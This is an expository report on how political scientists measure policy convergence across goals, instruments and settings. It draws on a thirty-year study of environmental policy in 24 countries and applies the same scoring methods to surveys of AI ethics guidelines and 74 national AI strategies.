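# Measuring whether international AI governance converges on goals, instruments and settings

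## Goals, instruments and settings: what it means for policies to converge

Policy convergence is an increase over time in the similarity of policies across a fixed set of jurisdictions or organisations. Political scientists have studied it since the 1960s in fields from welfare to pollution control, mostly to find out whether trade, treaties and the exchange of ideas lead countries to govern in the same way. They have recently begun to study it in artificial intelligence. Governments and AI companies have endorsed much the same aims for the technology, but many have chosen different means of reaching them, or none. Whether this is convergence depends on which part of a policy one compares.

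Suppose two countries both want cleaner air. One limits how much sulphur factories may emit, while the other sets no limit but taxes every tonne. Their policies share a goal but use different instruments. If the second country later replaces its tax with a limit twice as high as the first country's, the policies will share a goal and an instrument and differ only in the setting, which is the level of the limit.

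The layers of a policy are usually called its goal, instrument and setting. A goal is the policy's stated purpose. An instrument is the kind of means a government or company uses to reach that goal, such as a legal duty, subsidy, licence or voluntary code. A setting is the instrument's exact level, such as a limit value, a deadline, a fine or the trigger for a duty. In an example from Hall (1993), *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, if the goal is to ease the financial problems of the elderly, the instrument might be a pension, and the setting would be the level of benefit.

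*Assessing Instrument Mixes* (Howlett, Kim and Weaver, 2005) sorts policy instruments by the resource a government uses: information (advice, training), legal authority (regulation, licences), money (grants, loans, tax credits) or its own organisation (policing, public enterprises). A company writing rules for itself has no legal authority to use, so its choice of instruments differs from that of a government with the same goals.

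### Three orders of change in British economic policy

Hall distinguished goals, instruments and settings to explain how British economic policy changed between 1970 and 1989. Most of the time only the settings changed, which Hall calls first-order change. At least once a year the Treasury adjusted taxes, spending and interest rates in light of the previous year's results, while the goals and instruments of policy stayed the same.

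Less often, the government replaced an instrument but kept its goals, which is second-order change. In 1971 the Bank of England gave up direct controls on how much banks could lend and tried to manage credit mainly through interest rates. In 1976 the Treasury began to cap departments' spending in cash. It had planned spending by volume, and in 1974–75 total spending had risen by £4.9 billion more than published plans could explain.

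Third-order change alters settings, instruments and goals together. Britain went through one such change in these two decades, the move from Keynesian to monetarist policy, which began around 1976 and culminated after Margaret Thatcher's election in 1979. Keynesians thought the private economy was unstable and wanted the state to steady it through taxes and spending. Monetarists thought it was stable and attributed inflation to excessive growth of the money supply. With the move to monetarism, inflation replaced unemployment as the chief concern of policy, monetary policy replaced fiscal policy as the main instrument, and the government adopted fixed targets for monetary growth. Hall uses the term "policy paradigm" for a framework of ideas that determines which goals and instruments seem sensible.

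Civil servants and central bankers adjusted the settings and designed the new instruments, with little outside pressure. The change of paradigm, by contrast, came about through the press, the financial markets, the Conservative Party and a general election, even though most British economists were still Keynesians.

Later writers have disputed parts of Hall's theory of how policy change happens. Pemberton and Oliver, in *Learning and change in 20th-century British economic policy*, argue that a paradigm can fail without being wholly replaced. Howlett and Cashore (2007), in *Re-Visiting the New Orthodoxy of Policy Dynamics*, point to research on farm policy in the European Union, Canada and Australia, where small changes to settings and instruments added up to a new paradigm over two decades. If that is right, modest adjustments can alter a policy's goals without anyone announcing new ones.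 A researcher can accept these objections and still use Hall's three layers to describe what changed.

### From change in one country to convergence among many

Hall compared one country with its own past, but convergence involves several countries and needs a definition that applies to all of them. The standard definition, from Knill's *Cross-national policy convergence* (2005), is "any increase in the similarity between one or more characteristics of a certain policy" across a given set of jurisdictions and over a given period. The characteristics may be objectives, instruments or settings. Holzinger and Knill use the same wording in *Theoretical framework* for their study of environmental policy in Europe.

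The definition separates convergence, which is an increase in similarity over time, from similarity, which is how alike policies are at one moment. Suppose that 90 per cent of all pairs of countries match on whether they have an air-quality law, and 10 per cent match on the limit it contains. Ten years later the figures are 95 and 40 per cent. The countries are still far more similar in having a law than in the limit they set, but they have converged far more on the limit. (Researchers have several formulas for the increase, most commonly a fall in the spread of countries' values.) A single survey of national AI strategies, however thorough, can therefore show similarity but not convergence. The set of countries also has to stay the same, because adding countries between surveys can change the average even if no government has changed its policy.

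*What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?* (Bennett, 1991) lists five things that can converge: goals, content, instruments, outcomes and style. Content means the text of statutes and rules, and style means how a government reaches decisions, for example by consensus or open conflict. The article grew out of research on data protection law, where Bennett had found a high degree of convergence between Europe and the United States in the legal remedies for people whose personal data are held in computer systems. The laws share the principles that people should be able to see and correct records about themselves, and that the holder should not use those records for unrelated purposes, but they differ in enforcement. Sweden's Data Act of 1973 required anyone keeping a computerised register to obtain a licence from an inspection board. Britain's Data Protection Act of 1984 required data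 users to register with a newly created registrar. The US Privacy Act of 1974, which covers federal agencies, created no such authority and left individuals to go to court. How much convergence a study finds among these three statutes therefore depends on whether it compares their principles or their enforcement.

Howlett and Rayner (2006), in *Convergence and Divergence in ‘New Governance’ Arrangements*, found a similar split in European strategies for managing forests and fisheries. Across sectors and countries, general aims and ideas converged to a limited extent, while the tools for carrying them out diverged significantly, a pattern that can fairly be called "divergence within convergence". Their explanation is of some interest for AI because so many international AI texts are voluntary. International and regional bodies prompted the strategies, but international law did not require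 governments to follow a common design, and they gained no competitive advantage by doing so. Domestic officials and industries, whose capacities differed, were therefore able to design the strategies themselves.

Bennett's list also includes outcomes, the actual effects of the policies that governments adopt. Holzinger and Knill measure only the policies themselves, called outputs, because they think too many other things influence outcomes. They also call the adoption of a programme a poor predictor of its implementation. *State of the art*, by Holzinger, Jörgens and Knill, describes a group of studies from the 1980s which found that industrial countries regulated the environment in widely differing styles but chose to act on much the same risks, with much the same successes and failures in reducing pollution. A finding that two governments use the same instrument is therefore weak evidence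 that they get the same results, and a finding that they use different ones is no evidence that their results differ.

Convergence alone does not show why laws have become more alike, or that governments have been copying each other. Copying is a form of diffusion, which Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, define as the influence of other units' policies on the policies of one unit, where a unit is a country, state or city. Diffusion is a process and convergence is an effect, and either can occur without the other. As Knill notes, countries with ageing populations may reform their pensions in similar ways without looking abroad. A government that does borrow a foreign policy may rework it until little of the original is left.

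Studies of environmental policy disagree about whether independent responses to similar problems contribute to convergence. According to Holzinger and colleagues, Jänicke and Weidner compared thirty countries and attributed convergence to international regimes and organisations, explicitly ruling out independent responses. Busch and Jörgens followed 22 policy innovations through 43 countries and also found strong international influences, but concluded that independent responses had played an important role. Distinguishing international influence from independent responses requires evidence about who knew of whose policy and when, because the degree of similarity between policies cannot separate the two.

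### Why settings may be the easiest thing to change and the hardest to agree on

Holzinger and Knill adapt Hall's layers slightly. They compare policy presence (whether a country has any policy on a matter, whatever its instrument or setting), then instruments, then settings. They expect convergence to be highest on presence and lowest on settings.

This seems to reverse Hall's account, in which settings are the layer that governments change most readily. Holzinger and Knill reject the inference that settings should also converge easily, which many readers draw from Hall and which Knill had earlier reported. Their reasoning seems sound, since Hall was explaining change within one country. A finance minister can change a tax rate in a single budget, but there are so many possible rates that two ministers choosing freely will seldom pick the same one. Countries match on presence once each has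 a policy, but to match on a setting they must also have similar instruments.

Part of the expected order follows from these definitions. If a match on settings requires a match on instruments, and a match on instruments requires that both countries have a policy, then at any one moment there cannot be more matches on settings than on presence. The expected order is therefore close to a truism about similarity at a given moment. But convergence is growth in matches, which can follow a different order, as the figures of 90 and 10 per cent showed, so the expectation about convergence is a real hypothesis that could turn out false.

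Presence and goals can also vary separately. Two countries may each have a fisheries policy, one to protect the fish and the other to protect the fleet. Or they may sign the same declaration of aims but only one may legislate, so that they share a goal but differ on presence. The second situation is very common in AI governance, so it is worth keeping goals as a separate layer alongside the three that Holzinger and Knill use.

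### When one policy's means is another's end

All of this depends on telling goals from instruments, which often can't be done by looking at the item alone. For example, safety testing is an instrument in a government's plan to protect the public from dangerous AI systems. If the government founds an institute to do the testing, then testing is the institute's goal, and the institute will have its own instruments, such as agreements with companies for access to their models.

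Houlihan, in *Sport policy convergence*, describes the same difficulty with Olympic medals. Governments have spent heavily on elite athletes in similar ways but for very different reasons. East Germany wanted diplomatic recognition, Australia wanted parity with a former imperial power, and China wanted confirmation of its standing as a world power. Olympic success is a goal for a sports ministry but an instrument for a foreign ministry, and Houlihan wonders whether a study of convergence here should compare sport policies or foreign policies.

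Howlett and Cashore argue that Hall's three layers mix up whether an item belongs to the ends or the means of a policy with how abstract it is. They separate the two by dividing both ends and means into three levels of abstraction, and they fill the resulting six cells with examples mostly from forestry and conservation.

| | Abstract | Programme level | On the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ends** | Goals: environmental protection, economic development | Objectives: saving the habitat of a species | Settings: the size of the protected zone along a stream |
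| **Means** | Instrument logic: a preference for coercion or for persuasion | Mechanisms: tax incentives, public enterprises | Calibrations: the level of a subsidy, mandatory or voluntary guidelines |

Safety tests belong in the middle column of the grid regardless of whose policy is being classified, because they are more specific than "protect the public" and less specific than "test for forty hours before release". Their row depends on whose policy it is, since they are a mechanism in the government's plan and an objective in the institute's charter. The grid therefore limits the disagreement to the choice of row but does not settle it.

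Whether policies appear to converge can depend on the level of detail at which they are compared. Houlihan imagines three countries in which the gap in spending per head on youth sport halves over ten years. At the start, all three pay for it from the education budget. By the end, one uses the welfare budget, another uses the sport ministry's, and only the third still relies on education. Spending levels have converged even though the funding sources have diverged, so anyone judging whether "funding" has converged has to specify which they mean.

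The grid needs two adjustments to match the vocabulary above. Howlett and Cashore use "setting" only for ends and call the corresponding detail of means a "calibration"; here, "setting" covers both. They also treat the difference between mandatory and voluntary guidelines as a calibration. From here on, a legal duty to test and a voluntary promise to test count as different instruments, because whether a measure is binding is what people most want to know about AI policy. Merrill and White, in *Bridging Ends and Means*, propose also recording the group that a policy targets, as a link between its ends and its means. Where a numerical cut-off decides who falls into that group, the cut-off is a setting.

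Capano and Engeli's *Using Instrument Typologies in Comparative Research* compares five widely used classifications of policy instruments and finds that they put the same tool in different classes. Schneider and Ingram group penalties with incentives, since people comply in order to avoid them, while Vedung groups penalties with regulation, since they coerce. If one country fines companies that skip a safety test and another pays companies to run it, the two policies count as similar under Schneider and Ingram's scheme, because both use incentives, but as dissimilar under Vedung's, because one regulates and the other pays. Readers cannot interpret a finding of convergence on instruments unless the study publishes its list of classes.

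The rest of this report classifies each item as a goal or an instrument relative to the purpose stated in its own document. A duty to test is an instrument in a law whose stated purpose is public safety, while testing is a goal in the founding charter of a testing body. Governments have motives that they do not write down, as the history of Olympic funding suggests, and this rule will miss them. However, two people reading the same document can check each other's classifications.

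## Forty environmental policies in 24 countries, 1970 to 2000

The fullest attempt to measure these layers separately comes from environmental policy. Between 2003 and 2006, political scientists at five universities in Germany, the Netherlands and Austria ran ENVIPOLCON ("Environmental Policy Convergence in Europe") with money from the European Commission. They studied 40 environmental policies in 24 industrialised countries. For 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000, they recorded which countries had each policy, which instrument each country mainly used and any number its policy contained.

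Fourteen of the countries belonged to the European Union by 2000. The other ten were Norway, Switzerland, Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, Japan, Mexico and the United States. The policies ranged from limits on lead in petrol and zinc in rivers to eco-labels, recycling targets and forest protection. For *Environmental Policy Convergence* (Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer, 2008), experts in each country filled in a questionnaire, and the researchers checked the answers against existing databases. The data cover presence for all 40 policies, instruments for 28 and settings for 21.

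Holzinger and Knill did not include goals among their three levels, so the closest measure in the data is policy presence, which is only a proxy for a shared goal. Two of the 40 items come close to a stated aim. They record whether a country's legislation refers to sustainability and whether it refers to the precautionary principle (the idea that a government may act against a serious risk before the science is settled). None of the 24 countries referred to sustainability in its legislation in 1980, and 21 did by 2000. However, two items are too few to make a separate level.

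The researchers sorted instruments into 11 types: binding standards and bans, required technologies, taxes, subsidies, liability rules, planning, public investment, monitoring programmes, information, voluntary instruments, and a legal duty to buy electricity from renewable sources. The experts named only the dominant instrument for each policy. A country that bans a pollutant and also subsidises cleaner machinery is therefore recorded under only one type, and two countries with the same mix can count as different if their experts disagree about which part matters more. Binding standards were the most common type throughout, but their share of dominant instruments fell from 65 per cent in 1970 to 52 per cent in 2000, according to Knill, Sommerer and Holzinger's *Degree and direction of environmental policy convergence*.

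### Adoption, spread, catching up and rank

The simplest measure of convergence is the adoption rate, the share of countries that have a given policy. Averaged over all 40 policies, it rose from 11 per cent in 1970 to 26 per cent in 1980, 46 per cent in 1990 and 78 per cent in 2000. Some policies spread very fast. No country in the sample had a policy on the energy efficiency of refrigerators in 1990 (Japan had dropped an earlier one), but 21 had one in 2000.

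Adoption rates suit questions with a yes or no answer. For numerical settings, researchers usually calculate the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the countries' values (s) divided by their mean (x̄):

CV = s / x̄

Dividing by the mean makes limits in different units comparable. If three countries allow 10, 20 and 30 milligrams of a pollutant per litre, the coefficient is 0.41. If they move to 18, 20 and 22, it falls to 0.08. Political scientists call a fall in spread sigma-convergence, the kind that fits the definition of convergence as growing similarity.

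They also use three other concepts:

- Beta-convergence means that laggards change faster than leaders. Researchers regress each country's change over a decade on its level at the start. In the project's version the coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value indicates catching up.
- Gamma-convergence means that countries change places in a ranking by strictness. The formula is γ = (p − q) / (p + q), where p is the number of country pairs that keep their order and q the number that swap. A value of 1 means that no pair swapped, and lower values mean more reshuffling.
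- Delta-convergence means that countries move closer to a chosen model, such as the country with the strictest rules.

Beta- and gamma-convergence can both occur without countries' policies becoming more similar, because a laggard may overtake a leader and end up just as far ahead. The United States was an early leader on carbon monoxide from cars but became a laggard in the 1990s, when the European Union adopted a stricter limit.

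Different measures of convergence can give conflicting results for a single policy, as they do for lead in petrol. Seven countries regulated it in 1970 and all 24 did by 2000, which is complete convergence on presence. Countries with lax limits caught up with strict ones in the 1980s and 1990s, and the ranking changed considerably. But the coefficient of variation rose every decade, by far the most in the 1990s, which indicates divergence. This is probably partly because the average limit fell each decade. The coefficient is the standard deviation divided by the average, so when the average is close to zero, even small gaps between countries can make it large.

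None of this shows whether rules became stricter or laxer. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, distinguish the degree of convergence from its direction, since countries can all tighten their limits by the same amount without becoming more alike. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2009), in *Is There Convergence of National Environmental Policies?*, counted 918 changes to 17 numerical standards between 1970 and 2005, of which 865 were upward, towards stricter regulation. They counted the introduction of any limit as an upward change, however lax the limit was.

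### The pair approach, step by step

A more basic drawback of the coefficient of variation for this project is that it works only on numbers, so it cannot be used to compare a tax, a ban and an information campaign. To put all three levels on one scale, the researchers compared each of the 24 countries with every other, which makes 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs. The calculation runs as follows.

1. For presence, a pair scores 1 on a policy if both countries have it, and 0 if only one or neither does.
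2. For instruments, a pair scores 1 if both countries use the same dominant instrument, and 0 otherwise.
3. For settings, a pair receives a score between 0 and 1 according to the gap between its two values, a and b, relative to a reference range, R:

   similarity = 1 − |a − b| / R

If one country allows 2 milligrams per litre, another allows 5, and R is 6, they score 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.
4. The researchers add up each pair's points, up to a maximum of 89 (40 for presence, 28 for instruments and 21 for settings), and divide the total by the maximum. The average over all pairs is the similarity of the whole group at that date. They also calculate similarity for each level separately.
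5. Convergence is the later score minus the earlier one, excluding any item on which the pair matched fully at both dates.

The project's publications define R differently. *Methodological Pitfalls of Convergence Analysis* (Holzinger 2006) uses the largest gap between any two countries. The 2008 article by Holzinger and colleagues uses the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the countries' values, so that one extreme country cannot stretch the scale. The formula would give a negative score to two countries further apart than that distance, but since the scale runs from 0 to 1, such pairs presumably get 0.

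In both versions the researchers recalculate R at each date, so an even narrowing of the whole range leaves setting scores unchanged. When the three countries move from limits of 10, 20 and 30 to limits of 18, 20 and 22, the gap between the first two falls from 10 to 2, but the largest gap also falls, from 20 to 4, so the pair scores 0.5 both times. The coefficient of variation falls by four fifths, while the pair approach shows no convergence. Setting scores do rise when countries adopt limits or cluster on the same one.

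Step 5 corrects for saturation. Two countries that already match on a policy cannot converge on it any further, so convergence among similar countries will seem to slow down even if their remaining differences are disappearing at the same rate. In the 1990s, the similarity of the 24 countries on presence rose by .35. The average pair already matched on 30 per cent of the policies in 1990, so this rise closed about half of the remaining 70 per cent, and the corrected convergence score for the decade is .51. The correction makes no difference for the 1970s because almost nothing matched at the start of that decade.

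### What converged most

The table gives the results for each level. The convergence figures are corrected for saturation, so they can exceed the difference between two similarity scores.

| | Similarity 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | Convergence 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence (40 policies) | .03 | .12 | .30 | .65 | .09 | .20 | .51 | .27 |
| Instruments (28) | .06 | .21 | .38 | .61 | .16 | .21 | .36 | .24 |
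| Settings (21) | .00 | .07 | .17 | .33 | .06 | .10 | .18 | .12 |

The figures in the last column match the average increase in similarity per decade, though they look like totals for the thirty years. In total, similarity rose by .62 on presence, .55 on instruments and .33 on settings. Holzinger's remark that the whole period shows less convergence than the 1990s alone is true of the pace, but not of the total increase. The pace depends heavily on the period studied. A researcher with data only for the 1990s would have found countries converging on presence nearly twice as fast as they did over the full thirty years.

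Over the whole period, presence converged most, instruments second and settings least, as Holzinger and Knill expected. Settings also converged least in every decade, but the order of presence and instruments changed. In the 1970s instruments converged by .16 and presence by .09. The two were level in the 1980s, and presence moved clearly ahead only in the 1990s.

Governments in the 1970s probably did not agree on instruments before they agreed on what to regulate, even though the instrument scores for that decade are higher than the presence scores. The two rows cover different policies, and if the 12 policies without instrument data were mostly adopted late, they would have lowered the early presence scores. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in 1980 the average pair of countries matched on about 5 of the 40 policies (.12 × 40) but on about 6 of the 28 instruments (.21 × 28).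 A shared instrument requires a shared policy, so the instrument scores must use a somewhat different count. The reversal in the 1970s is therefore too uncertain to rely on. The finding that settings lag behind both other levels is much safer.

### Binding and non-binding rules

International law made a large difference. Holzinger divides the policies by whether a binding international rule existed. In this sample, that rule was often European Union law.

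| Convergence, 1970–2000 | Binding international rule | No binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | .44 | .20 |
| Instruments | .40 | .13 |
| Settings | .18 | .07 |

Where a binding rule existed, countries converged on instruments almost as much as on policy presence, but without one, only about two thirds as much. They converged much less on settings, even under binding rules. Holzinger and colleagues note that most European environmental law sets a minimum and allows members to go further, which helps to explain the gap. Germany, for example, set stricter limits for large power and heating plants than the European directive required. Car exhaust limits were an exception, because from 1989 the European Community fixed a single standard for all members.

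The comparison does not show that law caused the whole difference, because governments may find it easier to agree on binding rules where they already favour similar policies. Holzinger and colleagues think this is a minor problem, since governments often sign environmental treaties to commit themselves and others to policies that each would be tempted to avoid alone. The binding policies also overlap with those that affect trade, such as product standards, and trade-related policies converged more than the rest.

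To separate these influences, Holzinger and colleagues ran regressions on the 276 pairs of countries over the three decades. Pairs converged more if they joined the same international organisations or were both in the European Union. Pairs that shared long membership of organisations with a lot of contact between governments also converged more, even after allowing for binding law. The effect of contact was clearly positive for presence but slightly negative for settings, though the negative result was only weakly significant. Holzinger and colleagues infer that governments mostly learn general ideas from each other, not exact numbers. If the same is true of AI, international meetings should lead governments to address the same problems well before they align their numerical thresholds.

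Limits on heavy metal discharges into rivers and lakes are one exception. Holzinger and colleagues find that these limits became both stricter and more similar across countries, even though no binding international rule covered the discharges. Hungary, for example, copied Germany's limits.

### Renewable electricity in 2000

Only one of the 24 countries, Finland, promoted electricity from renewable sources in 1970. Ten did so in 1990 and 22 in 2000, according to Knill and colleagues' adoption rates. Those 22 countries form 231 of the 276 possible pairs, so about 84 per cent of pairs shared the policy in 2000.

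In 2000, 22 of the 24 countries promoted renewable electricity, but they used different means. Eleven relied mainly on subsidies or tax reductions, nine on a legal duty to buy renewable electricity, one on information and one on planning. The eleven form 55 pairs with the same main instrument and the nine form 36, so 91 of the 231 pairs match, or about 39 per cent. Most of these pairs therefore shared the goal of promoting renewable power but pursued it differently.

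Knill and colleagues describe the outcome as convergence towards two instruments. Austria and Poland, for instance, both switched their main approach from public investment to the duty to buy during the 1990s. An average over all pairs of countries hides this pattern, because a group split between two instruments can have the same score as one distributed differently.

The 39 per cent figure also depends on the list of instrument types. Subsidies and purchase duties both help producers of renewable power to sell it at a profit. If the researchers had grouped them as "support for producers", 20 countries would have shared an instrument and the proportion of matching pairs would have risen to 82 per cent.

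Countries had used five types of instrument at various dates for zinc discharges into surface water, but by 2000 every country with a dominant instrument used binding standards. Instruments for carbon dioxide from heavy industry instead became more varied. Three countries had a policy in 1990, each with a different instrument, and the number of instrument types rose to seven as more countries adopted policies. France, Germany, Ireland, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom all chose voluntary instruments, so some countries clustered even as the range of approaches widened.

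### When neither country has a policy

All the pair scores above treat two countries as dissimilar on a policy that neither has. Counting this joint absence as similarity instead reverses the main finding. Holzinger calculated the similarity of the 24 countries on policy presence under both rules.

| Joint absence counts as | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar | .03 | .12 | .30 | .65 |
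| Similar | .82 | .73 | .67 | .74 |

Under one rule the countries converged dramatically over thirty years, and under the other they ended up slightly less alike than they began.

If a share p of countries has a policy, both countries have it in roughly p² of pairs, and neither has it in roughly (1 − p)². If joint absence counts as dissimilar, the similarity score is p², which always rises as the policy spreads. If joint absence counts as similar, the score is p² + (1 − p)², which falls from 1 when no country has the policy to a half when half of them do, then rises back to 1 when all do. Average adoption was 46 per cent in 1990, close to the level at which this second score is lowest.

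Holzinger concedes that the question has no true answer, but she prefers to count two countries that both lack a policy as dissimilar. She argues that the result fits what happened, since countries adopted more and more of the same policies. This is a little circular, because the dispute is about whether that amounts to convergence. She argues more convincingly that it makes little sense to speak of similar policies where there are none, and even less to give two countries without any limit a perfect score for having the same limit.

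The other rule also has some merit, because two governments that have each considered a policy and decided against it do agree on something. Holzinger and colleagues would have scored a pair as similar if both countries had abolished a policy, but no such case came up. Data that record only whether a policy exists cannot distinguish a government that rejected it from one that has not yet considered it. In a new field such as AI, where many governments have no law on a given question, the choice of rule can determine the result before anyone compares the texts, so the safest course is to publish results under both rules.

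### Outliers, late adopters and the choice of sample

Removing one or two countries can also reverse a result. Holzinger compared the limits that 17 countries set for sulphur in gas oil in 1990 and 2000. The coefficient of variation rose from .77 to .98, which means the limits diverged. Without Bulgaria, whose limit was far from the others in 2000, it fell from .49 to .18, which means they converged strongly. For nitrogen oxides from cars, the coefficient fell from .92 to .38 across all 17 countries, but rose from .20 to .39 without Hungary and Ireland. All of the convergence came from those two countries, which were far behind in 1990 and had caught up by 2000.

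Leaving out Bulgaria is therefore more reasonable than leaving out Hungary and Ireland. Bulgaria's limit obscured what the other sixteen countries were doing, while Hungary and Ireland were the countries that changed, so dropping them removes the event under study. Someone has to look at the individual values to distinguish these cases, because a calculation of spread does not show the difference.

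Late adopters distort the measurement in a different way. Two countries had a limit for zinc in 1970, and sixteen had one in 2000. The coefficient of variation rose in each decade because every new adopter added another value. Knill and colleagues also looked at the middle half of the values, the box in a box plot. These values moved closer together in the 1990s, while a few outlying countries, especially Mexico, stayed far from the rest.

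Averages can mislead in the same way. The average limit for coliform bacteria in bathing water rose from 1,000 per 100 millilitres in 1970 to 8,000 in 2000, even though most countries with a limit in 2000 had become stricter by adopting one. Only Finland and Sweden had a limit in 1970, both at 1,000, and both later relaxed it. By 2000 eleven countries had a limit of 10,000, five had a stricter one and one had a laxer one.

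Late adoption probably also explains much of the difference between the two measures' results on binding rules. On the pair approach, settings converged more where a binding international rule existed. On the coefficient of variation, those settings diverged, from .10 in 1970 to .66 in 2000, while settings without a binding rule converged after 1980. But binding rules covered only three of the numerical settings in 1970 and twelve in 2000, so the coefficient was calculated for different policies as well as different countries over time. Among countries that already had a limit in 1990, Knill and colleagues found that the coefficient for binding settings fell from .67 to .52 by 2000.

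The pair approach handles newcomers better, but a country without a limit scores 0 with every other country, so adopting almost any limit raises its scores, even one quite unlike its neighbours'. Some of the rise in similarity on settings therefore comes from countries adopting limits. The sixteen countries with a zinc limit form only 120 of the 276 pairs, so the score would presumably have been no higher than .43 even if all sixteen limits had been identical. It would be more informative to report separately how many pairs share the policy and how closely those pairs agree, as in the case of renewable electricity.

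The overall figures describe the 40 policies studied, not environmental policy in general. The researchers could not draw a random sample because no complete list of environmental policies exists. They picked the 40 to test theories about international law and trade, and aimed for equal numbers with and without a binding international rule. A different mix would have produced a different average, because countries converged on the presence of policies with a binding rule more than twice as fast as on the presence of the others.

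### How much the pair approach solves

Results across the field are as inconsistent as these examples suggest. In *The analysis of policy convergence*, Pluemper and Schneider (2009) observe that almost as many studies have rejected the idea that policies converge as have supported it. Convergence may be less common than theorists believe. But Pluemper and Schneider suggest that the inconsistency may also come from the "variance approach" that dominates political science, in which researchers infer convergence from a fall in the spread of countries' policies.

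This inference can fail. Suppose six countries have limits of 10, 14, 18, 22, 26 and 30. Over ten years, the three strictest all settle on 10 and the three laxest all settle on 30. The countries within each group now have identical limits, but the coefficient of variation across all six has risen from .34 to .50. A researcher who looked only at the coefficient would report divergence and miss that two blocs had formed.

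The pair approach is also affected, with its average score falling from .53 to .40 if R is the largest gap. The two methods are closely related, since the variance of a sample is exactly half the average squared gap between its pairs. The pair approach uses plain gaps instead of squared ones, which gives extreme values less weight, and each country belongs to only 23 of the 276 pairs. Its main advantage is that it provides a score for each pair as well as the average. Here the individual scores would show six pairs in complete agreement and nine as far apart as the scale allows, which fairly describes two blocs. A researcher who publishes only the average loses most of this advantage.

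Another problem with using pairs, which Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge, is that the 276 pairs are not independent observations. When one country changes a law, its scores with all 23 others can change at once. The researchers expect any resulting bias to be limited, partly because pairs of European Union members made up only 91 of the 276 even in 2000. The overlap does not distort descriptions of how similar policies are, but treating related pairs as independent in the regressions can make an effect look more certain than it is. Weakly significant results are the most exposed to this, such as the finding that contact between governments slightly reduced convergence on settings.

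## What 74 national AI strategies have in common

The first large comparisons of AI policy looked at ethics guidelines. Companies, governments and campaign groups issued dozens of these in the late 2010s, and Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, examined 84 to see whether a global agreement was forming. Companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. Most of the rest came from universities, non-profits, professional bodies and international organisations. American and British issuers accounted for 34, and no African or South American country had issued any.

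Eleven principles recurred across the 84 documents, but none appeared in all of them. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47, while dignity appeared in only 13 and solidarity in 6. The exact order deserves little weight, because some categories were much broader than others. A document counted towards "justice and fairness" if it raised any of more than a dozen ideas, from equality to legal redress, but counted towards "trust" only if it raised trust itself.

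Jobin and colleagues found that documents naming the same principles disagreed about what those principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to carry them out. For transparency, some documents recommended that developers disclose source code, while others recommended disclosing the limits of a system or the money invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profits mostly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Some recommendations also conflict. Developers may need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, but people with more control over their own data may refuse to share it.

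Jobin and colleagues call the agreement on the five most common principles an emerging convergence, but their survey covers a single moment, so it shows that guidelines were similar, not that they were becoming more so. *Worldwide AI Ethics*, a larger study by Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, reviewed 200 guidelines and identified at least 17 recurring principles. It used a different sample and a different list of principles, so the rise from the 11 in Jobin's survey is little evidence of whether guidelines had changed. The study did find the same weakness on means. According to Nanowerk's summary, *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI*, most of the 200 documents neither suggest practical ways to implement their principles nor call for binding rules.

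### From 205 states to 74 documents

National AI strategies are a better test, because a government normally uses one to set out both its goals for AI and how it plans to achieve them. Canada published what is widely regarded as the first in 2017. Faveri and Bhasin (2026) made the most detailed comparison so far in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*. They searched for a strategy from each of 205 states, including some outside the United Nations, and found that 95 had published one by the end of 2025.

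A document qualified if it dealt only with AI and covered the whole country. This ruled out general digital strategies with a chapter on AI, as well as plans for a single ministry or industry. Faveri and Bhasin then dropped strategies they could not obtain or that were not in English. Where a government had updated its strategy, they kept each version as a separate document. This left 74 national strategies. They added three regional ones, from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries.

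The researchers sorted the contents of the strategies into goals (what a strategy aims to accomplish), approaches (the mechanisms for accomplishing it) and principles (the values to uphold in the process). They developed the codes by reading the strategies and noting recurring themes, rather than starting from a fixed list. The resulting codebook has 6 broad goals, 11 broad approaches and 5 broad principles, most of which have more specific codes beneath them. The researchers then reread every strategy and copied each passage that matched a code into a spreadsheet. Finally, they converted the spreadsheet to numbers, entering 1 if a strategy contained an item and 0 if it did not.

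Support for national AI research was most common, appearing in 71 of the 74 strategies, followed by ethical use of AI in 68. Building capacity was a goal in 61 and becoming an AI leader in 59. Human rights was a goal in 23 and national security in 15. Fewer than 30 strategies encouraged public consultation, and fewer than 30 focused on legislation or regulation. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that countries have converged on competitiveness, research and ethical use but still diverge on human rights, public participation and values such as inclusion. They call this divergence within convergence, a pattern Howlett and Rayner found in European strategies for natural resources.

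### The same counts, by pairs

Faveri and Bhasin give totals that can be used to compare the strategies in pairs on any single item, though they did not make that comparison themselves. The 74 documents form 74 × 73 / 2 = 2,701 pairs. The 23 documents with a human-rights goal form 253 pairs that share it, or 9 per cent of all pairs. If joint absence also counts as similarity, the 1,275 pairs formed by the 51 documents without the goal raise the total to 1,528, or 57 per cent.

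| Item | Type | Strategies (of 74) | Pairs in which both have it | Pairs alike if joint absence counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for national research | Approach | 71 | 92% | 92% |
| Ethical use of AI | Principle | 68 | 84% | 85% |
| Building capacity | Goal | 61 | 68% | 71% |
| Becoming an AI leader | Goal | 59 | 63% | 67% |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 | 9% | 57% |
| National security | Goal | 15 | 4% | 67% |

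The choice of scoring rule greatly changes the scores of rare items but barely affects those of common ones. AI leadership and national security have the same score in the last column because 59 of the 74 strategies include the first goal and 15 include the second, so 885 pairs of strategies disagree on each. Faveri and Bhasin nevertheless treat AI leadership as strong convergence and national security as divergence. They seem to use "divergence" for any item that few strategies contain, but countries are most divided on an item when half of them include it, and much less divided when hardly any do.

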